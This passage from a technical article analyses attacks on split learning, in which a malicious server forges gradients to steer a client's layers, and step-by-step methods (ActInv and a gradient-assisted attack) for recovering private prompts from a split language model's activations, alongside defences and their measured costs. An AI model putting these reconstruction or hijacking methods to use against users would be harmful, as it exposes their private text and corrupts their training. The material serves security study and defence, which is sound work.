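But encryption doesn't guarantee that the server computed the right function. Suppose the one-weight client encrypts its activation, z = 2, and sends it to the server. The server can subtract 4 without decrypting anything and return the encrypted result. The client decrypts it, gets −2, and moves its weight w from 1 to 1.4, as in the unencrypted attack. Over many rounds w tends to 2, although the server never sees an unencrypted activation. Encryption protects confidentiality here, but to protect integrity as well, the client would need proof that the server had performed the agreed calculation.

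Even without such a proof, the encrypted system described in *Make Split, not Hijack* needs a lot of time and traffic for training, although its server runs only one dense layer. Liu and colleagues consider homomorphic encryption impractical for fine-tuning language models at present.

### Two servers with half a secret each

*Make Split, not Hijack* uses function secret sharing, a lower-overhead technique that divides the server's work between two servers. It is designed for label-sharing split learning.

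1. The client adds a random mask, m, to its smashed data and sends both servers z + m. The numbers wrap around at a fixed maximum, so the sum reveals nothing about z to anyone who doesn't know m.
2. Each server receives one of two keys for every ReLU function in its layers. The keys take the mask into account, and neither reveals the function by itself.
3. Each server applies its key to the masked data. The two results add up to the correct output. For the dense layers, the servers use a different method that relies on random numbers prepared in advance.
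4. After back-propagation, the client adds the two servers' shares of the gradient and updates f.

The method assumes that the two servers don't collude, since together they could recover the data. *Split Happens* (Khan, Budzys and Michalas, 2025), by the same team, extends the method to the label-private arrangement, in which the client also keeps the last layer.

*Make Split, not Hijack* includes a proof of security against FSHA, and *Split Happens* relies on that proof. The proof assumes that the attacker controls one server and follows the protocol. A server that follows the protocol never forges a gradient, so the proof doesn't cover hijacking. The proof does show that one key doesn't reveal the function the servers are computing.

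A server that breaks the protocol could still change its share of the gradient. In the one-weight example, the honest gradient is z − 3. If one server subtracts 1 from its share, the client receives z − 4, and w again tends to 2. The server would have to know the agreed loss to steer w this precisely, and it couldn't observe the result. With one dishonest server, secret sharing should therefore prevent the usual reconstruction attack but not interference with training.

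Some protocols defend against dishonest parties. Khan and colleagues mention Pika, which divides the calculation among three parties and has a version that protects against malicious ones.

The table compares ordinary label-private split learning with the two-server version in *Split Happens*, for the smaller of the two networks tested. Each run made ten passes over the data.

| Dataset | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, two servers | Training time, ordinary | Training time, two servers |
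|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.3% | 97.2% | 1.4 minutes | 171 minutes |
| Fashion-MNIST | 89.7% | 79.2% | 1.5 minutes | 362 minutes |
| CIFAR | 65.8% | 45.8% | 1.2 minutes | 570 minutes |

Training traffic also rose to between two and four times the ordinary amount. Khan and colleagues link the loss of accuracy on CIFAR to the dataset's difficulty. But an earlier system that applied function secret sharing to the whole network reached 65.6% accuracy on the same data, so the sharing alone can't fully explain the loss. That system took 2,234 minutes to train, about four times as long.

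### Training the first layers on a local loss

A client can remove the hijacking channel by training f without any gradient from the server. In LocSplitFed, one of the methods in Liu and colleagues' survey, the client attaches a small auxiliary network, h, to its first layers and computes a loss from the auxiliary network's predictions:

θ ← θ − η · ∂L(h(f(x)), y)/∂θ

The client still sends smashed data to the server, which uses it to train its own layers. But g doesn't appear in the update, so the server can't choose what f learns. The client also saves time and traffic because it no longer waits for a gradient.

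The method assumes that the client has labels and enough computing power for the auxiliary network. Its main drawback is lower accuracy, because the auxiliary network has no information about which features the server's layers need and can train f to produce features that suit them poorly. Newer methods, such as FSL-SAGE and ESL-LEO, reduce this problem by regularly adjusting the auxiliary network to imitate the server's behaviour, but that would give a malicious server some control again. If the auxiliary network learned to imitate forged behaviour, it would train f towards the server's objective between adjustments.

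FedGKT, a method from 2020, limits the server's influence in a different way. Each client trains a small complete model of its own, and the server returns predictions instead of gradients. The client's loss rewards agreement with both the true labels and the server's predictions. In its simplest form, the gradient of this loss with respect to the client's prediction scores is

(p − y) + (p − q)

where p is the client's predicted probabilities, y is the true label written as probabilities, and q is the server's prediction. Every entry of p − q lies between −1 and 1, so a server can't overwhelm the labels by scaling up its message. It can still mislead the client. If it consistently sends false predictions and the client fits the combined loss perfectly, p settles halfway between y and q.

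A purely local loss fully protects the integrity of the client's first layers but not confidentiality, because the server still receives the smashed data and can study it without interfering.

### Freezing the first layers

The simplest way to remove the server's control is to freeze the first layers and have the client discard any gradient the server sends. StreamSL, another method in Liu and colleagues' survey, freezes these layers to save time. The client runs only the forward pass and sends one batch after another without waiting for a reply.

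Freezing the first layers works only if they already produce useful features. That is unrealistic for a network that starts from random weights, as the client's did in most of the hijacking experiments. It is more realistic for a language model, whose first layers have already been trained on a large amount of text. Even then, the frozen layers can't adapt to the client's data.

The protection also applies only to f. A malicious server can still train its own layers badly or plant a backdoor in them. If the client trains its final layers on the server's outputs, the server can still send those layers forged inputs. The smashed data also remains readable, and may be easier to read than before, because a server that knows the frozen weights has an exact copy of f.

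### Which layers language-model clients train

Systems for fine-tuning split language models differ in whether the client's layers change. Liu and colleagues describe extensive use, on both the client and the server, of methods that leave the original weights fixed and train small additions to them. The best known is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which replaces a weight matrix W with W + BA and trains only the thin matrices B and A. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and a rank of 8, this cuts the trainable weights from about 16.8 million to 65,536.

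At the other extreme, the client in *PrivTune* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2025) runs only the embedding layers, which turn tokens into lists of numbers, and the provider trains LoRA weights in the cloud.

| System | What happens to the client's first layers | Does a server gradient train them? |
|---|---|---|
| SplitLoRA | The client trains LoRA additions | Yes |
| Jin and colleagues' system | The client trains the first blocks, and the server's layers stay frozen | Yes |
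| StreamSL | They stay frozen | No |
| *PrivTune* | The client runs embedding layers, and training takes place in the cloud | Apparently not |

A server can still hijack a client that uses LoRA, because the client minimises whatever loss the server chooses. But the client updates only the matrices B and A, which may limit how far the server can reshape the activations. The server may still have enough control for a modest objective, such as making one attribute of the text easier to infer from the activations.

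Jin and colleagues protect the smashed data with two small networks that the client keeps secret. The first changes the activations before the client sends them, so that the server's copy of the model can't decode them. The second converts the server's reply into a form the client's final layers can use.

This protection doesn't remove the server's control. During back-propagation, the client treats the gradient for the disguised activations as the gradient for the original ones. A forged gradient would therefore reach the trainable blocks unaffected by the disguise. But the server would see only disguised activations, so its steering might be less accurate.

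*PrivTune* adds noise that makes each token's representation look more like that of an indirectly related token, with more noise on less important tokens. When tested on classifying film reviews, it reduced the success rate of attempts to recover the tokens to about 10% and lowered task performance by 3.33%.

Both systems assume a server that follows the protocol. Liu and colleagues' survey reports no tests of active hijacking on a split language model, so it remains unclear how well forged gradients work against LoRA or partly frozen transformers.

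### Recovering text from known layers

The best evidence about the risk of frozen layers comes from passive attacks. *What Does the Server See?* (May 2026) introduces one such attack, ActInv. It targets inference, when the client sends prompts to a finished model, and assumes that the server knows the weights of the client's layers. A client with frozen public layers is in the same position during training, because it also sends activations computed with weights the server knows.

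ActInv reconstructs a prompt in four steps.

1. The server starts with random token embeddings, one for each position in the prompt.
2. It runs them through its copy of the client's layers and compares the result with the activations that the client sent.
3. It adjusts all the embeddings together by gradient descent to reduce the difference, and repeats this 2,000 times.
4. It replaces each embedding with the nearest real token.

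The tests used ten models from the Qwen3 and Falcon3 families, with 0.6 billion to 30 billion parameters. The client held the first five blocks. Precision (the share of reconstructed tokens that were correct) and recall (the share of original tokens that the attack recovered) both exceeded 98% in most cases. On conversations between patients and doctors, the attack on the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model reached 99.9% precision and 99.5% recall. The attack did worst on the smallest Falcon3 model, with recall of about 92%.

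ActInv doesn't need much computing power. On the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, it took about seven minutes per prompt on one consumer graphics card.

Random noise gave the client little protection until it was strong enough to ruin the model's answers. On the smallest Qwen3 model with general questions, the attack's precision was 99.4% at a noise variance of 0.01 and 94.5% at 0.1. At a variance of 1, it fell to 3.6%, but the model's accuracy on its task collapsed too.

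Setting the smallest activations to zero worked a little better. The researchers describe the effect of removing up to 70% of them as modest. But precision on the same model and questions fell substantially, to about 70%, though much of the text would still be readable.

Keeping more blocks on the client also helped somewhat. With half of the activations set to zero, precision fell from 99.8% when the client held two blocks to 77.7% when it held seven. The researchers also propose PriPert, a more targeted defence that chooses the direction of the noise to disrupt reconstruction as much as possible while changing the server's output as little as possible. They report that it protected prompts considerably better than ordinary noise, with a small loss of performance.

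### What the gradients add

An attacker may also see gradients during training. *What Gradients Add to Text Leakage in Split Language Models* (October 2026) measures how much they help the attacker. In the main experiment, a client held the first six of GPT-2's twelve layers and trained on short passages from Wikipedia. The attacker watched the traffic without changing it. It had 32 public passages and the public version of the client's layers, but not the trained weights.

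1. The attacker ran the public passages through its copy of the layers and fitted a linear map from activations back to token embeddings.
2. For each position in a private passage, it used the map to list the 32 most likely tokens.
3. If it could see the gradients, it replaced half of that list with tokens that the gradients suggested. The loss at each position depends on the next token, so the gradient there contains a clue to that token.
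4. It built the text from left to right. At each position it kept the two versions whose activations best matched the observed ones.

The attacker recovered 94.20% of tokens from the activations alone and 97.38% when it also used the gradients. When the researchers substituted the gradients of a different passage, it recovered 93.91%, which confirms that the improvement came from information in the correct gradients.

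The difference was much larger for complete passages. The attacker reconstructed 13.71% of the 32-token passages perfectly without gradients and 37.77% with them. A small gain per token has this effect because every token has to be right. If errors were independent, a per-token accuracy of 94.20% would give about 15% perfect passages (0.942³²), and 97.38% would give about 43%.

Freezing f would hide these gradients from an outsider who watches only the first cut, because the server would have no reason to send them, but it wouldn't hide them from the server. If the client keeps its labels, the server still receives the response gradient to train its own layers and can calculate the gradient for the smashed data from it.

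The experiment also helps estimate how much confidentiality a client would lose by freezing its layers. With the client's exact trained weights, the attacker recovered 94.81% of tokens from the activations, barely more than the 94.20% it recovered with the public weights. Training had therefore done little to hide the text, and freezing this client's layers would have removed the server's control with almost no loss of confidentiality. However, the client trained on only 128 passages, and longer fine-tuning might have moved its weights further from the public ones.

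### Confidentiality and integrity in the same experiment

*What Gradients Add to Text Leakage in Split Language Models* also tests two defences, one for each kind of protection. In secret mixup, the client sends a mixture of 75% of the true activation and 25% of a decoy taken from earlier training data. The attacker then reconstructed at most 1.48% of passages perfectly, but it still recovered 83% to 91% of tokens. The defence protected names better than numbers, with the attacker recovering 48% to 66% of names and about 94% to 97% of numbers. It also raised the model's perplexity by 27% to 32%.

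The other defence, replica-median, is meant to protect integrity. Three copies of the server's layers process the same activations, and the system uses the median of their outputs. If one copy is dishonest, the median still lies within the range of the two honest copies' outputs. To stop hijacking, the client would need to apply the same rule to the gradients and have independent parties run the copies. The experiment did not include a dishonest copy, so it did not test this protection.

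Replica-median had little effect on the model's quality, raising perplexity from 36.05 to at most 36.62, or on how many tokens the attacker recovered. With three independent servers, the client would even send its activations to more parties, and the computation would roughly triple.

If a client trained its first layers privately and then froze them, the server would have no gradient channel and no exact copy of the weights. Parts of this approach already exist. Liu and colleagues describe SplitWiper, in which clients train their layers briefly on their own data, freeze them and send the smashed data only once, and DualGuard, a defence for language models that starts with local training to move the client's weights away from the public ones.

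The combination would still leave the client open to passive attackers that learn to imitate f from its activations. Brief private training might not hide much either, since the public and trained weights differed only slightly in the GPT-2 experiment.
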